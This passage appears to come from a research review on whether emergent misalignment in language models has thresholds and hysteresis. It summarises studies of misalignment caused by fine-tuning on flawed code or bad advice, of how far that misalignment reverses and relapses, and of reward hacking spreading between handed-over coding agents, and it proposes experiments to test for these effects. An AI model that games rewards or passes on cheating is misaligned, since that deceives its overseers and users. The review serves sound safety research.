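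*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) proves that if a small share of cheating tends to grow with each handover between agents, it will probably reach a chosen level and stay above it for a given number of handovers, even after the agent that first cheated has left. The growth factor per handover acts like an eigenvalue of a map, with a critical value of 1.

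Group conduct doesn't always have a threshold. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found a roughly linear relation between the "alignment proportion" in groups of language models and the problems in those groups, using a dataset that covered 16 languages. A smaller pilot had suggested that the problems escalated suddenly as the proportion increased. In the larger dataset, adding a bend at the midpoint did not improve the fit, though this test could have missed a bend elsewhere.

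### Why a quick reversal doesn't prove two stable states

Emergent misalignment is often much easier to undo than to cause. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of flawed code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5 percent misaligned.

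Hysteresis compares parameter values, so this difference between amounts of training does not establish it. In the earlier example, bad data raised the log-odds by 0.01 per step and took 700 steps to produce a misalignment rate of 50 percent. If good data lower the log-odds by 0.1 per step, they undo the change in 70 steps. The tenfold difference comes only from how much each step changes the log-odds. The example has no stable states, since the model stays wherever training leaves it. Also, the researchers used 6,000 examples, but fewer might have caused the shift.

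Training on good data alone also sets the share of bad data to zero. If the misconduct then disappears, the misaligned state is not stable at that share, just as a railway vehicle stops hunting at a low enough speed. The aligned and misaligned states could still both be stable when half the data is bad.

Differences between datasets can be mistaken for a lasting effect of training history. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With answers of similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

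Reversal can also be incomplete or fail. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 10,000 harmless examples. GPT-4o then appeared aligned on ordinary questions, but when the prompt asked for answers as code, 0.41 percent were still misaligned, compared with none before the original fine-tuning. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one kind of corrective training reduced misalignment from risky financial advice but had no effect on misalignment from bad medical advice.

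Huang and colleagues found better evidence that history matters. They made models misaligned, retrained them until their misalignment rate returned close to its original level, and then exposed them to bad data again. Models with more bad training in the first stage relapsed faster. The misalignment rate alone therefore doesn't fully describe a model's state, just as displacement without velocity doesn't fully describe a mast's. But the experiment compared how fast the models changed, not the states they settled into.

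### A sweep that would show hysteresis

To test for two stable states, researchers could raise the share of bad data in small steps, training at each step until a continuous measure of conduct stops changing, and then lower it again in the same steps. If there is hysteresis, conduct at the same share would settle at different levels on the way up and on the way down. A quicker test would train two copies of the model, one aligned and one misaligned, on the same half-and-half mixture of good and bad data. If they converge, the difference was only a delay. If they stay apart however long training continues, both states are stable at that mixture. Either test would need several random seeds, answers of equal length and a learning rate that doesn't fall toward zero, since that would stop the models from changing and preserve any difference.

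*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) calculates what a threshold, jumps and hysteresis would look like in a network's workload rather than its conduct. The network's router divides input between two subnetworks and increasingly favors whichever one it already uses more. If this feedback is strong enough, slowly varying a bias toward one subnetwork produces jumps and hysteresis in the load, as in the cusp equation.

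*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) comes closer to such a test with real language models. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The control parameter was β, which scales the effect of those preferences. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The second group ended with worse scores for logic and following formats. It also scored lower on resisting false claims, the closest of these measures to conduct, but with five seeds that difference was not statistically significant.

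Pollanen calls this hysteresis, but the second group trained twice as long, which could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would include models that spent all 400 steps at 0.01, and others that reached 0.01 from below. The sharpness of the change is also uncertain. In single Mistral runs, the score for resisting false claims rose by about 2 between β = 0.006 and 0.008, but its standard deviation across seeds at 0.006 was about 0.9. A Qwen model changed smoothly over the same range of β.
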